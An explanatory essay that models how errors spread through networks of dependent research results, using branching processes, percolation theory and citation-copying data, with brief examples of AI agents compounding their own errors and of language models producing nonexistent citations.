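# Models of how errors compound when research builds on unvalidated research

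## Research as a network of results that depend on one another

Errors compound in research when a mistake in one result makes later results that depend on it wrong. For example, a chemist may identify a new compound with another laboratory's software, or a physician may draw a conclusion from trials that other hospitals ran. If the software or the trials are faulty, the new work may be wrong even if the chemist or physician was careful. Researchers seldom wait for someone to validate a finding before they use it, partly because using it is one of the main ways to learn whether it is correct.

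The large literature on unreliable findings has mostly counted findings that fail, without tracing whether the error began there or in earlier work. It is therefore of limited use for estimating how much later work is wrong because earlier work was. In *Is This Correct?*, a mathematical study of how knowledge accumulates, Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues (2022) write that work on scientific error mostly ignores research that is incorrect because it builds on incorrect prior research. They attribute this to such dependencies being hard to understand and control.

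### A graph of six results

A simple example has six results, numbered in order of publication. Result 1 is a measurement, and result 2 is a piece of analysis software. Result 3 uses the measurement. Result 4 runs the software on the measurement, so it needs both. Result 5 starts from the conclusion of result 4. Result 6 extends result 3, and its introduction mentions the software as an example of recent progress.

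A dependency graph has an arrow from each result to every later result that depends on it. The five arrows in this one go from result 1 to 3, 1 to 4, 2 to 4, 4 to 5 and 3 to 6. The passing mention in result 6 gets no arrow because result 6 doesn't depend on the work it mentions.

Suppose the software has a bug. Result 2 then has a primary error, meaning a mistake in its own reasoning or data. Result 4 has an inherited error, because its authors did everything right but used a faulty tool. Result 5 also has an inherited error, though its authors may never have heard of the software. A contaminated result is one with either kind of error, whether or not anyone has found out, so the bug has contaminated three of the six results. An auditor who looked only for mistakes in each paper's own work would report an error rate of one in six, even though half the results are contaminated.

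Fixing the bug does not correct results 4 and 5. Someone has to trace the affected results and redo them, which requires knowing which results depend on which.

### Citing is not depending

Reference lists are a poor guide to which results depend on which, partly because authors don't always read what they cite. *Theory of citing* (2011) traced copying through misprints that recur across reference lists, and concluded that most citations to renowned papers are copied from other papers' lists. It also describes an earlier check of 148 papers that cited both a well-known book and an article whose title the book had misquoted. Of these papers, 34 repeated the book's mistake.

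Even researchers who have read a work may cite it without their argument depending on it. A chemistry case shows how much this matters. In 2014 Willoughby, Jansma and Hoye published a protocol, with scripts, for calculating a molecule's expected nuclear magnetic resonance signals, which chemists could use to match a newly isolated compound to its structure. In 2019 another group reported that one script's output varied between operating systems because they sort files differently. Journalists reported errors in more than 100 studies.

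In *Towards Knowledge Maintenance in Scientific Digital Libraries with the Keystone Framework*, Fu and Schneider (2020) examined the ten papers that the 2019 report had listed as affected and found that six were not. Three of the six cited the protocol to justify a standard curve fit, two used only steps that come before the faulty script, and one only mentioned a past success of the general method. The other four used the protocol to calculate the signals behind a main finding, but they were wrong only if their authors had run the supplied script on an affected system, and the papers did not state whether they had.

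Fu and Schneider call a citation that a main finding depends on a keystone citation. The models use the same idea, here called an essential parent, which is an earlier result that a new result needs in order to hold. A systematic review has many essential parents. Fu and Schneider mention a review of vitamin K for preventing fractures that needed correction after journals retracted three of its seven studies. Fu, Schneider and Blake (2021), in *Finding Keystone Citations for Constructing Validity Chains among Research Papers*, argue that a scientific knowledge graph should ideally make such dependencies explicit. At present a reader has to work them out paper by paper.

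Statistics on citation links cannot replace that work. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) found that papers citing an already retracted paper had about three times the odds of retraction in the next three years as papers from the same journal and year. Being cited by a retracted paper predicted retraction at least as strongly, which fits clusters of problematic papers citing one another. The excess retractions could therefore come largely from shared bad practice, with few caused by errors inherited from cited papers.

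Formal mathematics is the exception, because when someone writes a proof in the language Lean, the software automatically records every premise the proof invokes. In *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) extracted the dependency graph of Lean's main library, which contains 308,129 definitions, theorems and other declarations, linked by 8.4 million dependencies. About three quarters of those dependencies do not appear in the source text because Lean inserts them itself. A human author's list of what a proof relies on would omit most of them.

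### The quantities

Six quantities describe how contamination gets into a network of this kind.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Primary error rate | Share of new results with a mistake in their own reasoning or data |
| m | Essential parents per result | Mean number of earlier results that a new result needs in order to hold |
| τ | Transmission probability | Chance that a wrong essential parent makes the result built on it wrong |
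| L | Validation lag | Mean time from a wrong result's release until someone finds it out |
| A | Parent age | Mean age of an essential parent at the moment a new result builds on it |
| c | Contaminated share | Share of new results with a primary or an inherited error |

In the six-result example ε is 1/6, c is 1/2 and m is 5/6 (five arrows, six results).

τ can be less than 1 even though a result needs its essential parents, because a parent can be wrong in a respect that the new work never touches, or wrong by too little to change the conclusion. *AvalancheBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on business-data questions where some answers feed into others, illustrates this on a small scale. When an agent answered one question incorrectly, it also failed many, but not all, of the questions that relied on that answer.

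L, the time it takes to find a fault, and A, the age of work when others build on it, matter mainly in relation to each other. The fault in the chemistry script went unreported for about five years. Zheng, Fu and Schneider, in *How does a piece of unreliable code impact its citing publications?*, compare two of the 286 publications that cite the protocol. Teixeira and Alvarenga used the risky step in a 2016 paper, when the protocol was two years old and they had no way of knowing about the fault. That paper's main contribution may be unreliable. Tang and colleagues used the same kind of calculation in 2023, when the protocol was nine years old, and cited the 2020 correction. If researchers mostly build on work that is older than the time it takes to find faults, they will stop using most faulty results before those results do harm. Anything that lets people build sooner without finding faults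 sooner makes harm more likely.

Treating "found out" as "no longer used" is a simplification. In the 2026 retraction data, retracted papers still received about two thirds as many citations as comparable papers in the year after retraction, and about half as many the year after that. Some of those citations will be criticism or passing mentions, but probably not all.

### The chain rule

The simplest model of compounding ignores the network and follows a single line of reasoning. Suppose an argument has n steps, needs all of them, and each step is sound with probability 1 − ε, independently of the rest. Then the whole argument is sound with probability

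(1 − ε)^n

If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance that every step is correct falls to 50% after about 69 steps and 37% after 100. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps it takes to reach 50%, to 138.

The rule is familiar in AI from the computer scientist Yann LeCun's 2023 argument that if a language model gets each token (a word or piece of a word) wrong with probability e, a text of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) notes that this holds tightly when errors are independent and loosely otherwise. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that the formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that mistakes are never corrected.

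AI agents are convenient for testing this because researchers can run the same kind of task thousands of times. The results do not fit the formula for independent compounding well. Sinha and colleagues planted errors in models' records of their own earlier work and found that the models then made more mistakes, although models that reason before answering did not show the effect. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on short and long tasks. One model succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks four times as long, where the formula predicts 33%. The paper interprets such gaps as a sign that an agent tends to persist in an error once it has made one. But average success across all ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, which is a smaller drop than the formula's prediction of about 34%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats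 independent compounding as a useful null model and not as a confirmed law, which seems about right.

*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) describes an experiment on 304 software bugs arranged in 100 sequences. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct copy of the code, and 36.5% when they had to start from their own earlier changes. Building on their own unvalidated work therefore lowered their success rate by 22.4 percentage points, and this drop is separate from the ordinary difficulty of getting many fixes right in a row.

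Research departs from the chain rule in larger ways than agents do. One is that the rule gives the odds for a single argument, whereas a wrong result may have hundreds of later results built on it, or none. Another is that results depend directly on several earlier ones. Suppose every result depends on two others, both essential, going back ten generations with no overlap. The latest result then rests on 2,046 others, and at a 1% error rate the rule gives it roughly one chance in a billion of being sound. In practice the dependencies overlap a great deal, which reduces the number of results involved, but mature sciences do rest on long chains of earlier results and are plainly not all wrong, so something must be stopping errors from being passed on.

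Several parent results can support the same conclusion independently. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) opens with the philosopher Charles Peirce's 1868 remark that reasoning should be like a cable of many slender fibres, not a chain. If three methods give the same value for a constant, a flaw in one need not invalidate the value, so none of the three is strictly an essential parent.

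The chain rule cannot represent correction. Roush (2013), in *Justification and the Growth of Error*, presents this as a paradox. Proof-checking, consulting an expert and gathering more evidence all add steps. If every added step increases the potential for error, then checking one's work makes it less reliable, which almost nobody believes.

### How wrong results come to light

Direct validation means checking the work itself, as when a referee goes through a proof or a colleague reruns code on the original data. It can happen on or before the day of release. The Lean software always checks a proof before accepting it, so the lag in catching a faulty one is effectively zero.

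Indirect validation means testing a result by what follows from it, such as whether a prediction succeeds, whether a repeat of the experiment agrees, or whether later work that relied on the result runs into problems. The chemistry glitch surfaced this way. The group that reported it had been working out the structures of compounds from a cyanobacterium and had not set out to audit scripts.

Much of the checking in science happens incidentally, when scientists try to use earlier results. For *Self-correction in science*, Peterson and Panofsky (2021) interviewed 60 scientists on the reviewing board of the journal *Science* about when they repeat other people's work. Purely "diagnostic" replication, done to see whether a claim is true, was rare. "We'd never replicate it for the purpose of replicating it," a biochemist told them. The scientists often did "integrative" replication, reproducing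 a finding because they wanted to use it. They started out trusting the finding and didn't follow the original method strictly, so a failure can be hard to interpret. It may mean that the finding was wrong, or it may be due to a change in the method, such as a substitute reagent.

This is why indirect validation arrives late. It has to wait until somebody wants to build on the result, and that is also when the result can first do damage. Some exposure comes before the test more or less by construction. (Results that nobody uses may never get tested, but they also contaminate nothing.)

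Several of the interviewed scientists thought that this was good enough, since fields drift toward true findings and wrong ones become dead ends. *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (Ioannidis, 2012) disputes that correction happens by default. Errors can also still compound when a field quietly abandons a finding, because new work stops building on it but results that already depend on it stay in the record with no warning.

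Automated research makes the problem more acute, because an AI system can now go from an idea to a finished paper without waiting for anything outside the computer. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) warns that completing this workflow can come to be treated as research success. Google's AI Co-Scientist, for instance, proposes hypotheses that still need laboratory work, such as the cell experiments that confirmed some of its drug candidates for leukaemia. In the essay *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) predicts, without measurements, that there will be too much output for humans to independently replicate more than a fraction of results. Whether this lack of replication would lead to runaway contamination depends on how the six quantities combine.

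Four kinds of model address different parts of the problem of compounding errors. Branching models, borrowed from the study of epidemics and family trees, estimate how many later results one error reaches before someone finds it, and whether it eventually stops spreading. Percolation models estimate the share of all results that have an unbroken path back to some error. Queueing models estimate how long a result waits for validation when new results arrive faster than checkers can validate them. Checking models describe how often, and how far back, researchers must check the earlier work behind new results for errors to disappear. The main checking models are the cumulative knowledge processes that Ben-Eliezer and colleagues introduced. *Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes* (Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues, 2024) extends them to results that build directly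 on several earlier ones.

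## How one error spreads before it is found

The simplest way to follow a single error is to treat it as the founder of a family and model its descendants as a branching process. The theory began with surnames. *A mathematical theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2007) recounts that many prominent British families had died out by the nineteenth century. Some observers concluded that greater intellect came with lower fertility, but mathematical analysis then showed that chance alone would extinguish a large proportion of surnames. In the model, each man has a random number of sons, each son has a random number of sons of his own, and the surname disappears if a generation has no sons. Branching processes also describe nuclear chain reactions and the early stages of epidemics.

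In research, the "children" of a wrong result are the later results it directly contaminates before anyone finds the fault. The average number of children per wrong result is the error reproduction number, R. In the six-result example, the buggy software had one child (result 4), which also had one child (result 5). Result 5 had none, so the error stopped spreading at a cluster of three results, including the software.

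If every wrong result has R children on average, it has R² grandchildren on average, R³ great-grandchildren, and so on. When R is below 1 these numbers shrink toward zero. Every lineage then dies out sooner or later, and the mean size of the whole cluster, original included, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

This is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. A small rise in R therefore matters much more when R is already close to 1.

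Epidemiologists also use the formula in reverse, to estimate R from the sizes of clusters. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution of Stuttering Chains*, analysed 209 cases of monkeypox from the Democratic Republic of Congo in the early 1980s, when people caught the virus from animals and occasionally passed it on. Chains averaged about 1.4 cases, which gives an R of 0.30. Detailed records of who infected whom gave the same estimate with the same margin of error. This is encouraging for measuring R for research errors, because counting the results an error affected is easier than tracing how it passed from one to the next. But people are more likely to notice large clusters than errors that affected no other results, and missing the small clusters will make the estimate of R too high.

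When R is above 1, each generation is larger than the last on average, and a lineage may last forever. It can still die out early by luck. The chance is easiest to work out if later results build on a wrong result at a constant rate, however old it is, and the chance that someone finds the fault is also the same every month. The next event in the life of a wrong result is then either a new contamination, with probability R/(1 + R), or a discovery, with probability 1/(1 + R). A discovery ends the lineage. A new contamination leaves two undetected wrong results, and both of their lineages have to die out. So if q is the chance that one lineage dies out,

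q = 1/(1 + R) + [R/(1 + R)] × q²

The solutions are q = 1 and q = 1/R, and the smaller one is the probability that an error dies out. With R at 1.25, for example, 80% of errors die out even though contamination grows on average. *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* gives the equivalent formula for disease, in which one case starts a major epidemic with probability 1 − 1/R. If an outbreak starts with several unrelated cases, all of their lineages must die out to prevent an epidemic. The same applies to errors, so a field that makes many is unlikely to have them all die out by chance. Ten unrelated errors with an R of 1.25 have only an 11% chance of all dying out.

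If an error's lineage keeps growing, its growth eventually has to slow down because it reaches results that other errors have already contaminated. The share of the literature that ends up contaminated requires a separate calculation.

### What determines R

A standard way to calculate a reproduction number is to multiply, for each age of an infection, the rate at which the patient infects others by the chance that the patient is still infectious, then add up the products over all ages. *The Failure of R0* (Li, Blakeley and Smith?, 2011) compares several methods and concludes that only this one reliably gives the average number of secondary cases. For research errors, "still infectious" becomes "still undetected". The derivation below is an original combination of standard results, not a published model of research error.

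In a literature of constant size, where each new result has m essential parents on average, each result must also end up with m dependants on average. Suppose that use fades exponentially with age, so that the mean age of an essential parent is A. A result of age a then gains new dependants at the rate (m/A)e^(−a/A). If the result is wrong, it makes each dependant wrong with probability τ, the transmission probability. Suppose also that people find faults at a constant rate, with a mean validation lag of L. The chance that a wrong result is still undetected at age a is then e^(−a/L). Adding up over all ages gives

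R = ∫ τ × (m/A)e^(−a/A) × e^(−a/L) da = m × τ × L/(A + L)

The last factor, L/(A + L), is the survival share, s, which is the chance that a wrong result is still undetected when a later result builds on it. It depends only on the ratio of L to A, so doubling both the lag and the parent age leaves R unchanged.

As a running example, take three essential parents per result (m = 3), a transmission probability of 0.4, and a mean parent age and validation lag of 24 months each. These are round numbers for illustration and not measurements. They give a survival share of 0.5, so

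R = 3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6

and the mean cluster is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 results, including the original. The average hides a lot of variation. With these values a wrong result has a 58% chance of contaminating nothing at all, and a minority of larger clusters brings the mean up to 2.5.

The derivation assumes that finding the original error does not reveal the later errors built on it, so each must be found separately. If whoever finds the original error also traces the results that depend on it, clusters will be smaller than the formula predicts.

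It also assumes that the literature is not growing. Simkin and Roychowdhury point out that in a growing literature the average paper eventually receives more citations than it has references, because the later papers that could cite it outnumber the earlier ones it could cite. The same applies to dependants. If the literature grows by 5% a year and the rest of the running example stays the same, R rises from 0.60 to 0.63 and the mean cluster from 2.5 to 2.7. This correction is small, but would be larger in a fast-growing field.

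### How ageing limits the damage

Because researchers lose interest in old results, R can never exceed m × τ, however long the validation lag. The survival share can approach 1 but never exceed it, so even if nobody checks anything, an error directly contaminates, on average, at most τ times the number of results that will ever depend on it. If interest never faded, R would be proportional to the lag, and a long enough lag would push it above any limit.

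The table compares the running example with a case in which use starts at the same rate but never fades. In both cases an undetected error initially contaminates one new result every 20 months.

| Mean validation lag | R, use fades with age | Mean cluster, use fades | R, use never fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.24 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 24 months | 0.60 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 72 months | 0.90 | 10 | 3.6 |
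| 120 months | 1.00 | no finite mean | 6.0 |
| Nobody checks | 1.20 | no finite mean | no limit |

At a lag of 24 months, lineages always die out if use fades, but may not if use stays constant. With fading use, R rises above 1 only if the lag is more than ten years. If each result had two essential parents instead of three, R could not exceed 0.8, however long the lag. Slow validation is therefore not enough for contamination to run away. Results also have to depend on enough earlier work, and errors have to carry over often enough.

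The ceiling is less reassuring for individual results because it is an average, and some results have far more dependants than others. If 500 later results will depend on a piece of software, a bug in it could directly contaminate 200 of them at a τ of 0.4. Use of standard tools may also fade very slowly, which would put them closer to the last column of the table.

### Why the spread of lags matters

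Two fields can have the same mean lag but different amounts of contamination. The running example assumes that people find errors at a constant rate, so some errors last a few weeks and others many years. If every error instead lasted exactly 24 months, the survival share would be 0.63 and R would be 0.76, and the mean cluster would be 4.1 instead of 2.5. If people found half of all errors on the day of release and the other half after 48 months, the mean lag would still be 24 months, but R would be 0.52 and the mean cluster 2.1.

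Most use of a result comes soon after it is published. Adding a year to an already long lag before an error is found therefore does little harm, because few people are still building on the result by then, but shortening a brief lag prevents much more. If a few errors that took decades to find inflate the mean lag, it will make the problem look worse than it is.

An important exception is when the errors that take longest to find are concentrated in one specialty. Suppose people find 90% of errors immediately and the other 10% after 20 years. The mean lag is again 24 months, and R averages only 0.12. But these calculations assume that every contaminated result is equally likely to be found late. If the late-found errors are all in one specialty, where researchers build mainly on each other's work and nobody checks much, R within that specialty is 1.2, so contamination could keep growing there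 even though the average for research as a whole is low.

Variation also affects the sizes of clusters when R stays the same. In South Korea's 2015 outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS, five of the 186 patients caused 79% of the infections. *Exploration of Superspreading Events in 2015 MERS-CoV Outbreak in Korea* (Choe, Kim and Lee, 2020) compares three models of the outbreak, all with an R of 0.96. If all patients are equally infectious, 38% of them infect nobody. If patients recover at a constant rate, so that some stay infectious much longer than others, 51% infect nobody. In the model fitted to the real outbreak, 85% infect nobody.

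More variation in how many people each patient infects produces more dead ends, along with a few much larger outbreaks. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* notes that large outbreaks can happen even when R is below 1. The number of later results that depend on a finding probably varies at least as much as the number of people a patient infects. If so, a long run of harmless errors is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

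### Copied misprints

Mistakes in reference lists are much easier to trace than false findings, and they are one of the clearest measures of how errors pass from paper to paper. *Read before you cite!* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2003) examined about 4,300 citations to a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless and found 196 with a misprint in the volume, page number or year. There were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Authors are unlikely to make the same slip independently that often, so most of the repeats must have come from copying.

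To estimate how common copying was, Simkin and Roychowdhury modelled how a citation passes from paper to paper. Each new author finds the reference in a randomly chosen paper that already cites the original. With probability r the author takes the details from the original, and otherwise copies them from the citing paper, misprints included. Either way, there is a small chance of a new misprint. After many citations, the model gives

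r = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D)

where N is the number of citations, T the number with a misprint and D the number of distinct misprints. With the figures for the 1973 paper, r is 0.22. It falls to 0.17 with a correction for the limited number of citations. They concluded that only about 20% of citers had read the original.

This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data, since an author can read a paper and still copy its reference details from elsewhere. In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* (2005), Simkin and Roychowdhury applied the same formula to twelve physics papers and got values of r from 11% to 58%. Pooling the papers gave a median of 18%, with a 95% probability that the true value was below 34%.

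They also examined some objections, none of which changes the estimate of copying much. Some authors had repeated their own earlier misprints, and allowing for this raised the simplest estimate for the 1973 paper from 23% to 29%. When they compared 88 supposed misprints with the original articles, 16 were mistakes in the citation database. Some slips are more likely than others, but a misprint with a one-in-fifty chance would have appeared about four times among the 196, and one appeared 78 times.

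Citations to the 1973 paper contained 196 misprints, of which 45 were distinct, so each distinct misprint appeared 4.4 times on average. By the cluster formula, this average corresponds to a reproduction number of 0.77, which is also the model's probability that a new author copies the reference from another paper without adding a new misprint.

However, copying a misprint differs from relying on a false finding, because an author who copies a wrong page number can still reach the same scientific conclusions. So 0.77 is not an estimate of R for research errors, and it is probably too high to serve as one, because authors have more reason to check a finding that their own work needs than a page number. The misprints do show that a few errors can account for a large share of the copies.

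Language models have created a new version of the problem by citing papers that don't exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that 78.8% of the citations to non-existent papers in manuscripts submitted to the preprint server arXiv get past its moderators. Once published, these citations spread through bibliographic sources that researchers and AI systems treat as factual.

### Citations as a branching process

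Simkin and Roychowdhury later modeled citing as a branching process in *A mathematical theory of citing*. In their model, authors take about 10% of their references from randomly chosen papers of the previous year and copy the rest from those papers' reference lists. Each citation a paper receives one year therefore leads to an average of 0.9 citations the next, so the paper eventually stops being cited.

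In the model, small changes in the reproduction number have large effects when it is close to 1. If the total number of citations in the literature grows by 5% a year, the reproduction number rises from 0.9 to 0.945. For papers with 20 references each, this raises the average number of citations a paper ever receives from 20 to 38. The model reproduces the actual spread of citations only if some papers are inherently more citable than others. Some papers can then pass the threshold of 1, though the model's authors were unsure whether such papers existed or were an artefact.

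Golosovsky and Solomon (2014), in *Uncovering the dynamics of citations of scientific papers*, found evidence that they do exist. They followed 40,195 physics papers from 1984 for 25 years. Their model separates direct citations, by authors who find a paper in a journal or a search, from indirect ones, by authors who find it in another paper's reference list. Each citation leads to further indirect citations at a rate q, which fades by a factor of e^(−0.72) a year. This is an age-dependent branching process with a reproduction number of q/0.72. When that number is below 1, a paper with p direct citations ends up with a total of

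p/(1 − q/0.72)

This is the cluster formula with p founders instead of one. For a paper with few citations, the fitted values imply a reproduction number of about 0.28.

Their work supports the assumption that the use of a paper fades with age in a fairly stable way. The mix of ages in reference lists was almost the same for physics papers from 2010 as for papers across the sciences from 1982, although the average list had grown from 21.5 to 35 references. Their work provides no evidence about the other half of the derivation, how errors are discovered. The model treats citations to right and wrong papers alike, and citations fade in it because authors lose interest, not because anyone has found a mistake. Also, many of the citations will be to papers that the citing paper's results don't depend on.

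The reproduction number was also not constant. Authors who could reach a paper through two of the papers they were citing were about four times as likely to cite it as those who could reach it through one, and those with three routes were about nine times as likely. Highly cited papers have more such routes, so each citation makes further citations more likely. Papers with more than roughly 600 to 1,000 citations were still gaining them after 25 years with no sign of levelling off, and an ordinary paper could cross that threshold through early luck.

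False claims might behave similarly. A researcher who sees the same claim in three papers may assume it is well established, even if all three got it from one faulty source. R would then rise as the cluster grew, and a formula with a constant R would underestimate the largest clusters.

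## What share of all results ends up contaminated

R is the number of results that one error contaminates. The contaminated share of the whole literature is easier to find by starting from a new result and working backwards through the earlier results it rests on, looking for any that could have passed an error to it.

The mathematics for estimating this share comes from percolation theory, which studies when random connections form a path across a whole system. *Percolation on complex networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces the theory with the example of a porous stone in water. Neighbouring pores connect with some probability, and water reaches the core if connected pores form a path to it. When the probability is low, the connected pores form small, separate pockets. Above a critical value, one cluster runs through the entire stone. For a large square grid of pores, the critical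 value is exactly 1/2.

In a dependency graph, a link is open if it would pass on an error that nobody has caught yet. The chance of that is τ × s, the transmission probability times the survival share. A result with m essential parents therefore has, on average,

ρ = m × τ × s

open links. In the running example this is 0.6. A result is contaminated if it has a primary error, or if a path of open links leads back from it to a result that has one.

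### The balance equation

Suppose the contaminated share c is steady over time. A new result is sound only if its authors make no mistake of their own and none of its parents passes on an error. A given parent passes one on with probability τsc, because it must have been contaminated when it came out, must still be undetected, and must be wrong in a way that matters for the new work. If the parents are independent of each other,

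c = 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − τsc)^m

Like the formula for R, this is an original derivation. c is on both sides because today's results are the parents of later ones.

With a primary error rate of 5%, the contaminated share c in the running example satisfies c = 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.2c)³, which gives c = 11.3%. Of all results, 5% have a primary error and another 6.3% have only an inherited one.

When errors are rare and ρ is below 1, the equation simplifies to

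c ≈ ε/(1 − ρ)

The factor 1/(1 − ρ) is the mean number of results in a new result's open ancestry, counting the result itself. In the example it is 2.5, so a new result is exposed to the mistakes of 2.5 results on average, and the approximation gives 12.5%. The exact figure is lower because some results have more than one source of error.

One assumption is that researchers who learn that a parent is wrong replace it with a sound one. If they instead pick another result that hasn't been found wrong yet, c rises from 11.3% to 12.2%, and the threshold described below doesn't change.

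The balance equation also assumes that parents are independent. In practice, two parents of the same result often rest on the same earlier work, so they tend to be wrong together. This lowers c, because the wrong parents are concentrated among fewer results. In the extreme case where a result's three parents are always all wrong or all right, c is 9.3%. So the balance equation probably overstates contamination somewhat, at least where every parent is essential.

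### The threshold at ρ = 1

The approximation has no finite value at ρ = 1, where the behaviour of the full equation changes. In the table, the validation lag and the primary error rate vary, while the number of essential parents is fixed at three, the transmission probability at 0.4 and the mean parent age at 24 months.

| Mean validation lag | ρ | c if ε is 5% | c if ε is 1% | c if ε is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
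| 24 months | 0.60 | 11.3% | 2.4% | 0.25% |
| 72 months | 0.90 | 24.3% | 7.7% | 1.0% |
| 120 months | 1.00 | 33.1% | 16.1% | 5.3% |
| 240 months | 1.09 | 42.8% | 30.0% | 24.4% |

Making researchers fifty times more careful reduces contamination about 45-fold in the top row but by less than half in the bottom row. There, c levels off at about 24% as ε goes to zero.

Even very rare errors could contaminate about a quarter of results, because some results have open links that go back endlessly. At a ρ of 1.09, about 24% of results have an open ancestry that never ends, which will contain an error somewhere however rare errors are. The other 76% have an open ancestry that ends after a limited number of steps, so they are almost certainly sound if errors are rare enough.

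Runaway contamination is best defined as ρ above 1, because above that threshold care by individual researchers is no longer enough to keep contamination rare. Below the threshold, contamination is roughly proportional to the primary error rate, so halving the error rate roughly halves contamination. Above it, the only way to make contamination rare is to lower ρ by finding errors sooner, building on older work, or depending on fewer earlier results. A rising number of contaminated results would be a poor definition, since that number rises in any growing literature with a constant error rate.

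"Runaway" describes where the share ends up, and it can take a long time to get there. In the bottom row, contamination that starts near zero at first doubles only about every 14 years. A young field could be above the threshold for decades without looking much worse than its neighbours. (The same ρ with shorter lags and younger parents would play out faster.)

The threshold also depends on ancestries being long. *Random acyclic networks* (Karrer and Newman, 2009) models random networks whose links can only point back in time. The model closely matched how the chance of a citation varied with the dates of the two papers in a set of 27,221 high-energy physics papers from 1992 to 2003. Karrer and Newman also calculated how many direct and indirect ancestors a node has. If every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked, the newest node in a network with three links per node has an ancestry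 of about 400 nodes, including itself, however large the network is. That is a vanishing share of a large network, and there is no threshold. In a version where nodes that already have many links attract more, the calculation fails at an average of one link per node, because ancestries become too large to treat as separate trees.

Research is unlikely to resemble the first version, where a result is as likely to link to old work as to recent work. The earliest results in that version have hardly any parents, so a line of ancestors soon reaches the beginning. When researchers build mainly on work from the last few years, a line of ancestors passes through many generations, and the threshold of one open link per result applies.

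### Why one error can last forever while its share shrinks

In a literature of constant size, R and ρ are equal, because every link back from a new result is also a link forward from an older one. Boguñá and Serrano, in *Generalized percolation in random directed networks*, proved a more general version for static random networks. In these networks, the giant clusters of nodes with endless ancestries and of nodes with endless descendants always appear at the same point, even when linked nodes tend to resemble each other.

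Growth separates the two. Suppose the literature in the running example grows at a continuous rate of 4% a month, or about 62% a year, while new results still have three essential parents with a mean age of 24 months. Each new result is in the same position as before, so ρ is still 0.6 and c is still about 11%. But R is higher, because growth gives an older result more potential users. Adding up its expected contaminations as before, with an extra factor of e^(0.04a) for growth, gives

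R = mτ × (1/A)/(1/A + 1/L − 0.04) = 0.05/0.0433 ≈ 1.15

With R above 1, about 14% of errors start a lineage that never dies out. Such a lineage grows by about 0.7% a month, but the literature grows by 4%, so the lineage's share of new results halves roughly every 21 months.

R is therefore useful for judging whether a particular bug will still be causing problems in 20 years, and ρ for judging how far to trust a typical new paper. An R above 1 in a fast-growing field does not by itself mean that the field's results are becoming less reliable. However, fast growth may also lead researchers to build on younger work, which does raise ρ.

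### Hubs

The models so far assume that every result has about the same number of parents and the same prospects of being used. Real dependency graphs are much more uneven, mostly in how often results are used. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*, mapped the dependencies inside 48 proofs written for the proof checker Coq and five written for human readers, including Euclid's *Elements*. In the proof of the four colour theorem, claims typically depend on about three others, and few depend on many more. Fewer than 1% of claims have more than ten dependants, but a few have hundreds of times the average number.

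Whether such hubs make runaway contamination more likely depends on how many parents the hubs themselves have. Schwartz, Cohen and colleagues, in *Percolation in Directed Scale-Free Networks*, give the condition for a random directed network in which a node has j incoming links and k outgoing ones. A giant cluster exists if

⟨jk⟩ ≥ ⟨k⟩

where the angle brackets mean an average over all nodes. If only a fraction q of the nodes or links remain, the critical fraction is ⟨k⟩/⟨jk⟩. In a dependency graph j is a result's number of essential parents and k its number of dependants. The ratio ⟨jk⟩/⟨k⟩ is then the average number of parents that a parent has, which can differ from the average for all results because a result with many dependants counts many times. For networks like this, the m in ρ should be that ratio.

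If the number of parents is unrelated to the number of dependants, the ratio is m and hubs don't change the threshold. If the two are related, hubs can change it a lot. Schwartz and colleagues studied the web pages of Notre Dame University, which had an average of 4.6 links in each direction. ⟨jk⟩ was about 200, compared with about 21 if there had been no correlation, because pages with many incoming links also tended to have many outgoing ones. The giant cluster would therefore persist until only about 2% of pages were left, compared with 22% without the correlation.

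A small change to the running example pushes ρ over the threshold. Suppose 10% of results are syntheses with nine essential parents each, and half of all dependencies are on these syntheses. The other results average 2.3 parents, so the overall average is still three. But the average parent now has 5.7 parents, which raises ρ from 0.6 to 1.13. If that 10% were instead basic measurements with one parent each, ρ would be only 0.42.

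Formal mathematics looks more like the second case. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project to formalise a large body of group theory in Lean, lists the five declarations that are referenced most and the five that reference the most others. The lists don't overlap. The most referenced declarations are definitions, while those that reference the most others are theorems at difficult points in the proofs. Two lists of five are thin evidence about a whole network. Li and colleagues, who studied Lean's main library, also warn that its dependency graphs mix mathematical structure with the way the language organises things. In empirical research, the correlation could well be positive, because reviews and merged datasets are widely used and also depend on a lot of earlier work.

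Schwartz and colleagues also found that the threshold can vanish, so that a giant cluster exists however few links are open, but only if the numbers of links in both directions are heavy-tailed. This is unlikely with research errors, because the average number of parents of a parent can't exceed the largest number of parents any result has, and no argument depends directly on thousands of separate results.

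Even when hubs do not change the threshold, they make the contaminated share vary more over time. The balance equation averages over the many periods when no hub is wrong and the few when one is, so in most years the actual share will be below that average.

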